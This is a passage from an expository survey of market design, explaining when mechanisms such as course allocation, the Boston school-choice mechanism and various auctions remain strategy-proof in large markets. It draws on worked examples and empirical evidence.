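| Nearest grid lines | 5,937 and 6,137 | 3,860 and 4,060 | |
| Rounded count | 6,137 | 4,060 | 10,197 |

If one student of the first type claims to be of the second type, the counts become 6,019 and 3,981. The rounded counts stay the same, and so do the prices. All students have the same distribution of token budgets, so at unchanged prices a false report only gets her the schedules that suit somebody else. She could change the prices only if one of the counts were next to a grid line. The chance of this is at most 3 in 200 for each type, or at most 3 percent in total.

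In general, with $n$ students and $\tau$ types, Nguyen and colleagues set the lines $\tau\sqrt{n}$ apart, and the probability that anyone can affect the prices is at most

$$\tau \cdot \frac{3}{\tau\sqrt{n}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The proof that A-CEEI is SP-L relies on random variation in other students' reports to hide the effect of any one student's report. Here the random grid hides that effect, so the guarantee holds separately for each set of reports and doesn't depend on what a student believes about the others. For any particular grid, some sets of reports fall next to a grid line, so the mechanism has to choose the grid at random and can't announce its position in advance.

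The mechanism loses some efficiency. In the example, it sets prices for 197 students who don't exist, so about 2 percent of the seats in popular courses may go unused. The loss shrinks as the market grows, but it depends heavily on the number of types, $\tau$. The lines are further apart when there are more types, which keeps $\tau$ out of the bound on influence, $3/\sqrt{n}$, but makes the rounding errors larger. With ten equally common types, the proof uses a market of 64 million students to keep the error within 10 percent. A far smaller market may be enough, but with anything like the number of types in real course allocation, the rounding would overwhelm the data. The large number of types, which made the SP-L bound uninformative for real schools, therefore reduces efficiency here.

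The mechanism can also exceed a course's capacity slightly. It first computes each student's lottery over schedules, and then needs a joint lottery over complete allocations that gives everyone the right chances, but there may not be one that respects every capacity. Echenique and colleagues give an example with two students and three courses, each with one seat. Each student has a 1/4 chance of each pair of courses and a 1/4 chance of nothing. On average, the two lotteries use exactly one seat in each course. But any two pairs share a course, so at most one student can have a pair, while the lotteries require 1.5 pairs on average. Nguyen and colleagues show that a few extra seats are always enough. If no schedule has more than five courses, for example, no course ever exceeds its capacity by more than four seats, so a school could hold back four seats per course from the start. Nguyen and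 colleagues leave efficient algorithms and empirical tests to later research.

### A forecast of the market

Echenique and colleagues keep every allocation within capacity and get an ex post guarantee without rounding, but the designer has to predict the market. She starts with a reference economy, a continuum with a given share of each type and a given number of seats per student. For this economy, she finds an efficient, envy-free assignment of lotteries and a weight for each type such that the assignment maximises the weighted sum of everyone's utility.

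When the real students report their types, the mechanism uses the same weights. It finds the lotteries over feasible allocations that maximise the weighted sum for the reported types, then chooses the one closest to the reference assignment. The result is always efficient with respect to the reports. If the real market closely resembles the reference economy, students receive nearly the lotteries intended for their types, and no one much prefers another student's lottery. A student who misreports gets nearly the lottery intended for some other type, which she would not have preferred to the one intended for her true type.

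Let $e$ be the distance between the reference economy and the reported one, measured by the shares of types and the seats per student. In a market of $N$ students, if $e$ is small enough and $N$ large enough, the most a student can gain by misreporting is

$$C\left(e + \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the reference economy but not on $N$.

The term $1/N$ reflects a single student's influence, which disappears as the market grows, and $e$ reflects the forecast's error. If students are random draws from the reference population, $e$ typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the guarantee improves with market size at about the rate that Azevedo and Budish found for SP-L. But if the designer expects 30 percent of students to be of some type and 40 percent turn out to be, $e$ stays at 0.1 or more however many students enrol. The weights that prevented envy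 in the reference economy may then favour some types over others, and students may gain by claiming to be of a favoured type. A school that runs the mechanism every semester could base its forecast on past reports, although new courses and teachers would change students' preferences each time.

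## Rules that reward misreporting at every market size

In most of the examples so far, a lie helped the person telling it because it moved a price, an admission cutoff or the time when an object ran out, and the same lie had a smaller effect in a larger market. But at the restaurant that considered only first choices, misreporting helped at any market size. Many American cities have assigned school places by much the same rule.

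Under the Boston mechanism, schools admit students in rounds. In the first round, each school considers only the students who ranked it first and admits as many as it can seat, using priorities and a lottery to choose among them. These admissions are final. In the second round, schools with seats left consider the unassigned students who ranked them second, and so on.

Suppose schools $a$, $b$ and $c$ each have seats for a third of the students, and every student values them at 1, 0.8 and 0. If everyone ranks the schools honestly, they all apply to $a$ in the first round, and a third get in. The other two thirds apply to $b$, where half of them get in, and the rest go to $c$. Each student's expected value is $(1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.6$. If one student instead ranks $b$ first, she is its only applicant in the first round, so she is sure of a place worth 0.8.

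Under deferred acceptance with one lottery for all schools, honest students with the best third of lottery numbers get $a$, and those with the next third get $b$. A student who ranks $b$ first gets it if her number is in the best two thirds, so her expected utility is $\tfrac23 \times 0.8$, or about 0.53. Her chance of getting $c$ is still one third, and she has given up her chance of $a$.

| Student's report | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
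|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ (honest) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $b, a, c$ | 0.80 | 0.53 |

These figures are the same with three students as with three million. As in the restaurant example, the whole gain comes from envy, so the Boston mechanism is manipulable in the large.

Misreporting stops helping a student once enough others do it. If four ninths of students rank $b$ first, ranking $b$ first gives a 3/4 chance at $b$, ranking $a$ first gives a 3/5 chance at $a$, and either choice has an expected value of 0.6. But if only a third of students know to rank $b$ first, they all get $b$. The other two thirds report honestly and compete for $a$, and $b$ is full by the time their second choices are considered, so their expected value is only 0.5.

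A variant called the adaptive Boston mechanism lets students skip schools that are already full. It wouldn't help these honest students, because $a$ and $b$ both fill in the first round and those who skip $b$ can only go to $c$. *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) shows that this variant is also manipulable in the large.

### Facts worth knowing about the market

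A student who knows which schools fill up in the first round can manipulate the Boston mechanism without knowing any other student's ranking. Several other mechanisms reward similar knowledge.

In a pay-as-bid auction, bidders benefit from predicting the lowest winning bid. Suppose bidders want one unit each, their values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and there are enough units for a fifth of them. If everyone bids honestly, the lowest winning bid is 80. A bidder who values a unit at 95 and bids 95 wins but makes no profit. If she bids just above 80, she still wins and makes almost 15. Under uniform pricing, she could bid 95 and pay 80 without having to predict the price.

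Some business schools use a bidding-points auction, in which students divide a fixed number of points among courses and each course goes to its highest bidders. A student needs to know each course's cutoff, the lowest bid that wins a seat. Suppose she has 90 points and likes three courses equally, and all three cutoffs are 60. If she divides her points honestly, she bids 30 on each course and gets none, but she can get one course by bidding all 90 points on it.

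In the Harvard Business School draft, where the order of choosing reverses after each round, the incentive to misreport depends on how quickly each course fills. In Azevedo and Budish's example, each student takes two courses, and each of the four courses has room for two thirds of the students. A third of the students rank the courses $A, B, C, D$, another third $B, A, C, D$, and the rest $A, C, D, B$. Two thirds of the students choose $A$ in the first round, so it is full by the end of that round or soon after. Course $B$ has seats until late in the second round.

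A student who honestly ranks $B$ first gets $B$, but by her next pick $A$ is gone, so she takes $C$. In a class of any size, she can instead claim to prefer $A$ and almost certainly get both $A$ and $B$, her two favourites.

Priority matching, which several regions of Britain's National Health Service once used for new doctors, gives each doctor-hospital pair a priority based on how highly they rank each other. It then makes final matches in order of priority, starting with pairs who rank each other first. A doctor whose favourite hospital is unlikely to take her can raise the priority of a match with her second choice by moving it to the top of her list. To do this, she needs a rough idea of which hospitals are popular and how they rank doctors like her.

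### A budget that follows the report

A mechanism can also reward misreporting in a large market where nobody can influence its prices. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (Highsmith, 2026) studies how agencies assign foster-care cases to caseworkers. Many agencies want every caseworker to receive the same number of cases, so they assign new cases in rotation and ignore preferences. Highsmith proposes a market in which caseworkers use tokens to buy chances of receiving future cases. To keep caseloads equal, the mechanism adjusts each worker's budget until she can afford exactly her share.

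Suppose half the cases involve young children and half involve teenagers. All workers prefer young children's cases, but some only slightly. Each worker values a teenager's case at 1 and a young child's case somewhere between 1 and 3, with half the workers above 2. The market clears when a young child's case costs two tokens and a teenager's costs one. Workers who value young children's cases at more than 2 buy only those, and the others buy only teenagers' cases.

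If each worker should receive ten cases, a worker who truthfully reports a value of 1.5 gets a budget of 10 tokens and receives ten teenagers' cases, worth 10 to her. If she reports 2.5 instead, her report implies that she wants the expensive cases, so the mechanism raises her budget to 20 tokens. She then gets ten young children's cases, worth 15 to her. In a large agency, her misreport hardly changes prices, but it still doubles her budget.

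Hammond's characterisation explains why adding workers doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. A worker's report hardly affects the prices, but it changes her budget and therefore the menu she chooses from. The adjustable budgets in the course-allocation algorithm created a similar opportunity to gain by misreporting, but that algorithm could change a budget by at most 0.01 tokens.

Highsmith proves that no strategy-proof (SP) mechanism can be both efficient after the cases arrive and balanced in the long run. The incentive to lie can still fade if the number of case types grows along with the number of workers. Suppose that types multiply no faster than workers, no type becomes too common, balance means equal numbers of cases, and preferences are random and sufficiently varied. Then, for any fixed amount, the probability that a worker can gain more than that amount by lying goes to zero.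 Workers can still change their budgets by lying, but with so many types to choose from, almost every honest worker gets cases close to her favourites and has little to gain.

Highsmith's simulations measured an upper bound on what a worker could gain by lying, as a share of the difference between her best and worst balanced allocations. With equal numbers of cases and a slowly growing list of types, the average bound fell from about 21 percent with four workers to 5 percent with 60. It also fell in simulations that added workers to a fixed list of types, although the example with two types shows that it need not disappear. When balance depended on the difficulty of cases, the bound could exceed 50 percent and didn't fall as the market grew. A worker may then gain by misreporting to get more of the lighter cases.

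### What families, students and bidders did

Boston has since abandoned the school choice mechanism that bears its name. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) had data on the rankings that families submitted but not on their true preferences, so they looked for a mistake that they could recognise whatever a family wanted. If more students rank a school first than it has seats, the school fills in the first round, so ranking it second is pointless. Doing so can also hurt the student, whose third choice may fill up in the meantime.

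Of the 15,135 students studied from the 2001–02 admissions, 2,910 (19 percent) ranked two such schools first and second. About 27 percent of these students (782) received no assignment. At least 63 of the unassigned students would have got a school on their list if they had left out their second choice. This number is small, but it includes only students harmed by one easily identified mistake.

Other families evidently knew not to rank a popular school second. The Lyndon elementary school had 50 places, and 151 students ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. At the Quincy school, which had 112 places, the numbers were 187 and 35. The drop does not seem to be just a matter of families favoring nearby schools. Many of the students who ranked the Lyndon first did not live close to it, and across the city the drop was larger at schools that had been more oversubscribed the year before.

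Parents also discussed the strategy openly. At a meeting in October 2003, a parents' group in the west of the city advised members who put a popular school first to choose a less popular one as a "safe" second choice. The school district's guide also suggested considering less popular schools. Fewer families seem to have followed such advice when ranking schools that admitted students from the whole city. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats and 618 students ranked it first, so the 536 who ranked it second had no chance of getting in.

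Between 77 and 86 percent of students, depending on the grade, got the school they had ranked first. This is weak evidence of success if families avoid listing their real favourites. In July 2005, the Boston School Committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report that fairness was a critical argument, because the old system put families who didn't understand it at a disadvantage.

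Evidence on the Harvard draft is more direct. Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon (2012) compared the rankings that students submitted with survey data on their true preferences. According to Azevedo and Budish, the comparison showed that students misreported strategically and that this reduced welfare compared with honest reporting. Students also did worse than they would have by misreporting optimally. In bidding-points auctions, Aradhna Krishna and Utku Ünver found harmful misreporting both in the field and in the laboratory. Some students in these auctions received none of the courses they bid for.

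Azevedo and Budish also review studies of government securities auctions. Hortaçsu and McAdams found considerable bid shading in pay-as-bid auctions. Other researchers found negligible shading in uniform-price auctions with as few as 13 bidders. Narasimhan Jegadeesh found that pay-as-bid auctions depressed the US Treasury's revenue during the 1991 squeeze, when the bank Salomon Brothers cornered an issue of notes.

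Countries that use pay-as-bid auctions tend to have more corruption and more concentrated banking, while those that use uniform pricing tend to have greater economic freedom. We would expect this pattern if Friedman is right that pay-as-bid auctions shelter established dealers. But a country with a few powerful banks may also be more likely to choose pay-as-bid auctions, so the correlation is weak evidence about their effects.

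The failures of priority matching in Britain also have more than one explanation. Alvin Roth attributed them to instability, since even honest reports can produce a matching that some doctors and hospitals would rather abandon. Azevedo and Budish emphasise that participants gain by misreporting in a market of any size. Deferred acceptance, which performed better, avoids both problems, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered more.

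### If every family played the game well

Better strategy by everyone wouldn't necessarily make the Boston mechanism work as well as honest reporting would. Ortega (2025), in *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism*, considers a market with $n$ students and $n$ schools with one seat each, in which all preferences and priorities are random. If everyone is honest, a student gets her favourite school only in the first round, so the number of students who do equals the number of schools that receive at least one first-round application. The probability that a given school receives none is

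$$\left(1 - \frac1n\right)^n \approx \frac1e \approx 0.37.$$

About 63 percent of students therefore get their favourite school. Under several other well-known efficient mechanisms, the share is about half.

The advantage disappears if families know one another's preferences and priorities and all respond optimally. Haluk Ergin and Tayfun Sönmez showed in 2006 that the equilibrium outcomes are then exactly the stable matchings. No stable matching is better for any student than the one from student-proposing deferred acceptance. Under that mechanism, each school receives about $\log n$ applications, so the chance that a student has the highest priority among applicants to her favourite school is about $1/\log n$. This is roughly 14 percent with 1,000 students and 7 percent with a million, and it goes to zero as the market grows.

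The average assignment depends on which equilibrium families reach. With 1,000 students, the average student gets about her seventh choice under honest reporting, but about her 145th in the worst equilibrium for students. In the best equilibrium for students, the average rank with $n$ students is of order $\log n$, as it is under honest reporting.

These results assume that families know everyone's preferences and priorities, which is unrealistic in a city. Ortega notes that the equivalence with stable matchings no longer holds when families know only their own preferences. When schools also break ties by lottery, some equilibria of the Boston mechanism can be better for students than deferred acceptance.

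The earlier example with schools $a$, $b$ and $c$ shows how, with one change. Only half the students, called flexible, now value $b$ at 0.8. The others, who are set on $a$, value it at 0.2. All students still have the same ranking, so deferred acceptance gives everyone a one-third chance of each school. The expected value is 0.6 for flexible students and 0.4 for those set on $a$.

In one equilibrium under the Boston mechanism, all students set on $a$ rank it first, as does one flexible student in nine. The other flexible students rank $b$ first. As before, five ninths of all students apply to $a$, so the chances of admission are 3/5 at $a$ and 3/4 at $b$. Flexible students still get 0.6, but students set on $a$ now get 0.6 instead of 0.4. By risking their first choice on $a$, these students can show how much they want it, which they can't do through a ranking alone.

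### Proxies that play the equilibrium

To reach this equilibrium, families must know how many students are flexible and work out what everyone will do. Azevedo and Budish prove that a designer can often have the mechanism do this for them. Their theorem starts from a mechanism $\Phi^n$ with a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for every distribution of types. In such an equilibrium, everyone knows the distribution but not the other participants' types, and each participant's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Write $\sigma^*_\mu(t)$ for what type $t$ does in the equilibrium for distribution $\mu$. The new mechanism has three steps:

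1. Participants report their types.
2. The mechanism calculates the share of each type among the reports, $\hat\mu$.
3. A proxy for each participant plays the original mechanism, using the equilibrium strategy for her reported type in a population with shares $\hat\mu$.

In symbols, the new mechanism is

$$F^n(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \Phi^n\big(\sigma^*_{\hat\mu}(t_1), \dots, \sigma^*_{\hat\mu}(t_n)\big).$$

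If the equilibria vary continuously with the distribution, this mechanism is strategy-proof in the large (SP-L). When everyone reports truthfully, it also produces the same outcomes in the large-market limit as the original equilibrium.

The second claim follows from the law of large numbers. If types are independent draws from $\mu$ and everyone is honest, the shares $\hat\mu$ approach $\mu$. The outcomes of the proxies' strategies then approach those of the equilibrium for $\mu$.

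The SP-L claim must hold even when the other participants misreport. Suppose their reports follow a distribution $m$ that differs from the distribution of their true types. Their proxies then behave as a population with distribution $m$ would in equilibrium. A participant's best reply is the equilibrium strategy for her true type in that population, which is what her proxy plays if she reports truthfully. The proof needs private values, meaning that her utility depends only on her own type and outcome, because otherwise the others' true types could also affect her best reply.

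Roger Myerson's older revelation principle also has a mechanism play equilibrium strategies on people's behalf, but the designer fixes the distribution in advance. In the school example, such a mechanism might assume that half the students are flexible and always send eight ninths of those who report being flexible to $b$. If 80 percent report being flexible, about 71 percent of students apply to $b$ and the other 29 percent apply to $a$, where they all get in. With a single round of admissions, a flexible student gets about 0.44 by being honest and 1 by claiming to be set on $a$.

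The new mechanism instead recalculates the equilibrium from the reports. It applies to $a$ on behalf of five ninths of all students, so the chances of admission are again 3/5 and 3/4. A flexible student gets 0.6 whether her proxy applies to $a$ or to $b$, so she gains nothing by claiming to be set on $a$.

Azevedo and Budish apply their theorem to this one-round version of the Boston mechanism. They show that for any distribution of types, the chances of admission are the same in every equilibrium and change continuously with the distribution. Sudden jumps between equilibria are ruled out because, if the chance of admission to one school falls, some students may switch to other schools, but none have a reason to switch to it. For example, if 40 percent of students are flexible instead of half, the chances fall from 0.60 to 0.56 at $a$ and rise from 0.75 to 0.83 at $b$.

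The resulting mechanism closely resembles a pseudo-market that Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 1979. If each student has one token, a guaranteed place costs 5/3 tokens at $a$ and 4/3 at $b$. One token then buys a 3/5 chance of admission to $a$ or a 3/4 chance of admission to $b$, the same as the equilibrium chances.

### When outcomes jump

Continuity is a strong assumption that many auctions violate. In a pay-as-bid auction, a small change in the distribution of values usually changes equilibrium bids only slightly. But a slightly lower bid can turn a winner into a loser, so a bidder's outcome may jump. The clearing price in a uniform-price auction can jump too.

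Azevedo and Budish therefore prove a second version under a weaker condition, quasi-continuity, which allows jumps as long as outcomes vary continuously in the regions around them. Where the original equilibrium is continuous, the conclusion is unchanged. At a jump, some SP-L mechanism gives participants a mixture of the outcomes that the original mechanism would produce for distributions very close to the true one.

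They also give examples that violate even the weaker condition, where the proxies fail to reproduce the original outcomes. These examples are far from practical market design, and they show only that this construction fails, since another SP-L mechanism might match the original. A designer who relied on such a sensitive equilibrium would also need participants to predict one another very accurately.

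The theorem doesn't settle whether cities should use proxies. Parents might find the mechanism hard to understand, and they would have to report how much they value each school, which is harder than ranking the schools. The benefit is also uncertain, because economists disagree about how much better the Boston mechanism's equilibria are in practice than deferred acceptance. If the difference is small, Azevedo and Budish consider deferred acceptance the better choice because it is simpler.

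## What decides whether one report stops mattering

A participant gains from misreporting either because she envies another type's outcome or because her report moves the aggregates in her favour. Azevedo and Budish's main theorem on incentives covers both cases. If a mechanism is envy-free, or envy-free but for tie-breaking (EF-TB), it is strategy-proof in the large (SP-L).

### Envy and influence

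As before, $P(s \mid r)$ is the probability that the shares of reports come out as $s$ when a participant reports $r$, and $U(r, s)$ is her utility from what someone who reports $r$ then gets. Her expected gain from reporting $t'$ instead of her true type $t$ is

$$\sum_s P(s \mid t)\,[U(t', s) - U(t, s)] \;+\; \sum_s [P(s \mid t') - P(s \mid t)]\,U(t', s).$$

The first sum is her average envy of type $t'$. If the mechanism is envy-free and at least one other participant reports $t'$, the term in brackets can't be positive. If nobody else reports $t'$, she has no outcome to envy, so envy-freeness doesn't restrict the term, but this becomes very unlikely as the market grows. When one participant in twenty is a $t'$, the probability is 0.6 percent in a market of 100 and negligible in a market of 1,000.

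The second sum depends on how much her report changes the odds of each set of shares. Azevedo and Budish (2018), in *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”*, derive the ratio of the two probabilities. If $m(t)$ is the expected share of type $t$ and $s(t)$ the realised share, then

$$\frac{P(s \mid t')}{P(s \mid t)} = \frac{s(t')/m(t')}{s(t)/m(t)}.$$

When both types turn up exactly as often as expected, the ratio is 1 and her report makes no difference to the odds. Suppose each type has an expected share of 20 percent, and the realised shares are 21 percent for $t'$ and 19 percent for $t$. The ratio is then about 1.1. In a market of $n$ participants, realised shares rarely miss their expected values by much more than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio is rarely much further than that from 1. For an envy-free mechanism, the gain from misreporting is therefore at most

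$$C\,n^{-1/2+\varepsilon}$$

for any $\varepsilon > 0$, where $C$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $m$ but not on $n$. The $\varepsilon$ in the exponent allows for the rare draws in which the shares are further off.

The argument about the second sum uses only the mechanism's anonymity. With a fixed list of types and independent reports, one report's influence vanishes under both the Boston mechanism and the Walrasian one, so whether a rule is SP-L depends only on envy. In the market for foster-care cases that Highsmith studies, prices stabilize as workers join, but workers still envy colleagues whose reports gave them larger budgets. Envy-freeness is also close to necessary. Echenique and colleagues credit Matthew Jackson and Ilan Kremer with showing in 2007 that a mechanism must be envy-free in the limit to implement its outcomes robustly, even approximately.

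### One extra head

Coin tosses show how large the influence is. Suppose 100 other people each toss a fair coin and report the result, and one participant can report whichever side she likes. Let $b(k)$ be the probability of exactly $k$ heads among the other 100. If she reports tails, the probability of $k$ heads in total is $b(k)$. If she reports heads, it is $b(k-1)$. Reporting heads makes every total up to 50 less likely and every larger total more likely. The probability that moves from the lower totals to the higher ones is

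$$\sum_{k=0}^{50} [b(k) - b(k-1)] = b(50) \approx 0.08,$$

because all the other terms cancel. With 10,000 other people it is about 0.008, and in general it is about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$.

Since utility runs from 0 to 1, this is also the most her report can change her expected utility. Some rules reach this limit. For example, if her utility is 1 when there are at least 51 heads and 0 otherwise, reporting heads raises her expected utility by exactly $b(50)$. A faster rate therefore requires a further assumption about the mechanism, such as the condition on demand in Watt's work on auctions.

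Fair coins are a favourable case, and the constant $C$ can be much larger for other distributions. If only one toss in a hundred comes up heads, an extra head shifts the distribution by 0.37 with 100 tosses and by 0.04 with 10,000. More generally, only people who make one of the same two reports help hide a participant's choice between them. Suppose 10,000 participants have 1,000 equally common types. About 20 of them report one of any given pair of types, so a switch between the two shifts the distribution by about 0.18, roughly as much as in a market of 20 people tossing coins. For students whose course ratings match nobody else's, the shift can be close to 1, and the theorem then gives almost no guarantee.

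Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that one can rarely tell from theory whether a market with, say, a thousand participants is large. They name double auctions as an exception. With uniformly distributed values and one unit per trader, six buyers and six sellers are enough to bring the outcome within one percent of efficiency.

### Why tie-breaking slows the proof

For EF-TB mechanisms, the published bound is weaker, at $C\,n^{-1/4+\varepsilon}$. Under random priority, someone near the end of the order may badly envy someone near the front. Before the draw, everyone has the same chance of an early place, so envy between types should be small in a large market, but the proof has to establish how small.

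Azevedo and Budish divide the lottery numbers, with high numbers better, into $K$ equal bands. By EF-TB, a participant of type $t$ likes her own outcome at least as much as that of any type-$t'$ participant in the band below. They therefore compare each band of $t'$ participants with the $t$ participants one band up, which leaves only the top band of $t'$ participants, about $1/K$ of them, without a comparison. After allowing for bands that hold different numbers of participants, average envy is at most $3/K$.

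That allowance is small enough only if each band's share of each type differs from $1/K$ by at most $1/K^2$. With $N$ participants of each type, the proof allows for random variation of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, so $K$ can't be much larger than $N^{1/4}$. Even with 10,000 participants of each type, the proof can use at most about ten bands, so it can't rule out average envy of 0.3.

The slow rate comes from the bands, which a direct comparison avoids. Let $v(\ell)$ be the lowest utility among $t$ participants with lottery numbers of at least $\ell$, or 1 if there are none. This function never falls as $\ell$ rises. Each $t$ participant gets at least $v$ at her own number. By EF-TB, each $t'$ participant gets something that a $t$ participant values at no more than $v$ at his number. Average envy is therefore at most the average of $v$ over the $t'$ numbers minus its average over the $t$ numbers.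 Since $v$ rises by at most 1 in total, this difference can't exceed the largest gap between the two types' cumulative distributions of lottery numbers. On average, that gap is at most about $2.5/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.025 with 10,000 participants of each type. The bound for EF-TB mechanisms therefore has the same exponent as the bound for envy-free ones. Both bounds can be far too high, since random priority is EF-TB and nobody can gain by misreporting under it in a market of any size.

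### Which premises matter

The theorem assumes a fixed, finite list of types, but the list of outcomes can be infinite. Azevedo and Budish apply it to the Walrasian mechanism, where a trader can end up with any of infinitely many bundles, provided that utility never exceeds 1 and an honest trader's utility never falls below 0. An infinite list of types is harder to handle. If bidders' values can be any number between 0 and 1, no two reports are alike, so no bidder's report is masked by identical ones. But a bidder who changes her report from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the price by only about $1/n$ when her rivals' values are evenly spread, because the price depends on how many values lie above it, not on the exact list. In a market divided into separate groups of three, each with its own objects, every agent keeps her influence however many groups there are.

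Without anonymity, even an envy-free mechanism can let one person's report matter as much in a large market as in a small one. Suppose a seller with plenty of units charges every buyer half of what Eve bids. Everyone faces the same price, so nobody envies anybody. If Eve values a unit at 10, she pays 5 by bidding honestly and almost nothing by bidding close to zero, however many other buyers there are.

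Most real markets treat some participants differently without going that far. Azevedo and Budish extend the theorem to mechanisms that sort participants into groups, such as buyers and sellers, or doctors with different qualifications. A participant can lie about her preferences but not about her group, and her outcome may depend on her group and on the shares of reports within each group. The same proof works, and only envy within a group matters. But the list of groups has to stay fixed as the market grows, so that every group becomes large. This rules out a match in which every hospital has its own strengths, because each hospital is then a group of one. Researchers have had to study such markets by following rejection chains instead.

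One report can stop mattering even when the others are correlated. Suppose the 100 coins all have the same bias, but the participant considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The tosses are then strongly correlated from her point of view, since a run of heads suggests that more heads will follow. Every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so her own report shifts the distribution by only 1/101, or about 0.01 instead of 0.08. The SP-L guarantee therefore holds when she is uncertain over infinitely many possible distributions, as well as over a few.

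Other kinds of correlation can destroy the guarantee. Suppose the 100 people are 50 couples who always disagree. Each person is still equally likely to say heads or tails, but the total is always exactly 50 heads. If a rule requires at least 51 heads, one additional participant decides the result. The same is true with 50 million couples and a threshold of 50,000,001. Her influence vanishes only if she is uncertain about the total, and independence is one of several possible sources of that uncertainty.

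Echenique and colleagues don't need that uncertainty, because lotteries in their mechanism change only gradually as the reported economy moves away from the designer's forecast. The other reports can be correlated or even dishonest, as long as their shares are close to the forecast.

The assumption of private values is much harder to relax. Suppose an oil lease is worth the same unknown amount $V$ to every bidder, the bidders' estimates are evenly spread between $V-10$ and $V+10$, and there are enough identical leases for a fifth of the bidders. If everyone bids her estimate in a uniform-price auction, the price is $V+6$ and every winner loses 6. A bidder with a high estimate would do better to bid less, even if she can't affect the price. Nobody would envy anybody if each estimate were the bidder's own value, but the leases are worth only $V$, so the winners would rather have lost.

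A mechanism designed for such goods can do better. *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (2025) studies agents whose private signals about an unknown state are independent conditional on that state. It constructs mechanisms that sort agents into three groups by their reported signals. In every sufficiently large finite market, no agent can gain by misreporting within her group or by claiming to belong to another. As the market grows, the mechanisms converge to the best one for the limit market.

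When a group of $d$ people misreport together, they can shift the distribution by at most $d$ times as much as one person can, so the influence of a group of fixed size still vanishes as the market grows. But a group that makes up a fixed share of the market gains influence, and none of this protects a mechanism against it. One percent of 100 coin-tossers is one person, who shifts the distribution by 0.08. One percent of 10,000 is 100 people, who shift it by about 0.68 if they all report heads instead of tails. In a market of a million, the shift is almost 1, because random variation in the other reports is tiny compared with 10,000 extra heads.

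Even small groups can have an advantage that doesn't depend on influence, because their members can share what they know. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) studies peer prediction, in which a rule pays people according to how well their reports predict those of others. Peer prediction relies on honest reports, though it is not a market. The paper proves that for any fixed group size of two or more, once enough people take part, some group whose members share their private signals can do better by misreporting together. After learning her partners' signals, a person whose own signal is low may expect other people's reports to be high.

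### What a continuum leaves out

A continuum model records the share of people who make each report, but not the exact count. This is harmless when outcomes vary smoothly with the shares. A rule that depends on the exact count, such as building a park only if the number of "yes" answers is even, has no counterpart in a continuum. Vaccari uses a rule of this kind to make people report honestly.

That check compares a certified remainder with the one that the reports imply, and it works for any number of types. Suppose sellers have goods of three qualities, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and all buyers are alike. An independent source adds up the sellers' quality numbers and announces the remainder after division by three. A false report by one seller changes the reported total by 1 or 2, so it always changes the remainder. However many sellers there are, three possible announcements are enough. At least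 three are needed because a single seller could have any of three qualities, and each must lead to a different announcement. With $K$ qualities and $L$ types of buyer, the smallest sufficient number of announcements is the larger of $K$ and $L$.

Every participant's report is decisive here, as in the park example, but each participant now knows which way her report will change the outcome. A seller who has heard the certified remainder and expects everyone else to report honestly knows that the truth will pass the check and any lie will fail it. She knows this because the announcement ties the other participants' types to her own, much as the couples' disagreements fixed their total.

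Detection works in every finite market in a growing sequence but fails in the continuum limit. A designer who started with the continuum and looked for a finite rule to approximate it would therefore miss a rule that relies on detection.

The same sensitivity makes the rule fragile. Suppose there are two qualities and two types of buyer, and each of a million participants has a one in a million chance of reporting the wrong type by mistake. By the formula from the park example, there is about a 43 percent chance that the number of mistakes is odd, which stops all trade. The remainder must also come from records outside the mechanism, such as a registry, because a remainder computed from the reports would always match them.

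Groups can defeat the simple check. If two sellers of different qualities swap their reports, all the counts stay the same, so even a complete public census would not reveal the swap. But if each prefers the trade intended for her own type, the swap leaves both worse off, and no payment between them can make it worthwhile. To catch groups of up to $r$ people whose lies do change the counts, the source can announce the remainder of each count after division by $r+1$. With two qualities and two types of buyer, 16 possible announcements are enough to catch any such group of up to three in a market of any size.

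### The six cases side by side

The table compares the six kinds of market.

| Market | What the manipulator moves | Why it moves in a finite market | What makes the effect vanish | Guarantee | Known rate for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange economy | Relative prices | Her supply is a noticeable part of the total | Prices that vary continuously, or uncertainty about the totals | Ex post where prices are continuous, otherwise interim | $1/n^2$ in the square-root economy; $n^{-1/2+\varepsilon}$ with a fixed list of types |
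| Uniform-price and double auctions | The clearing price | Her own bid may set it | Rivals whose demand responds to the price, or uncertainty about their demand | Interim; ex post with high probability if demand is strongly monotone | $n^{-1/2+\varepsilon}$; close to $1/n$ if demand is strongly monotone |
| Probabilistic serial rule | The times at which objects run out | She can reverse the order in which two objects run out | More copies of a fixed list of objects | Exact and ex post for a given utility function | Zero once there are enough copies |
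| Deferred acceptance, for colleges | Which students apply to her | A student she rejects may displace one she prefers | Empty seats elsewhere that stop rejection chains | Interim; students have exact strategy-proofness | $n^{-1/4+\varepsilon}$ in the published proof with a fixed list of types; none in general |
| Course allocation by A-CEEI | Course prices and, in the newer algorithm, budgets | Few students, if any, submit similar reports | Many more students than types | Interim | $n^{-1/4+\varepsilon}$ in the published proof; uninformative for real schools |
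| Boston mechanism, pay-as-bid auctions and similar rules | Nothing, or only her own budget | She gains without moving any aggregate | Nothing, unless the rule changes | None | The gain need not shrink |

Besides market size, two things explain much of the difference between the rates. The first is how the aggregates respond to a report. When demand is smooth, a bidder has limited influence for almost any set of rival reports. When demand is flat, she has no influence in most cases but a lot of influence in a few. Random variation can make those few cases unlikely but can't rule them out, which is why so many of the guarantees are interim.

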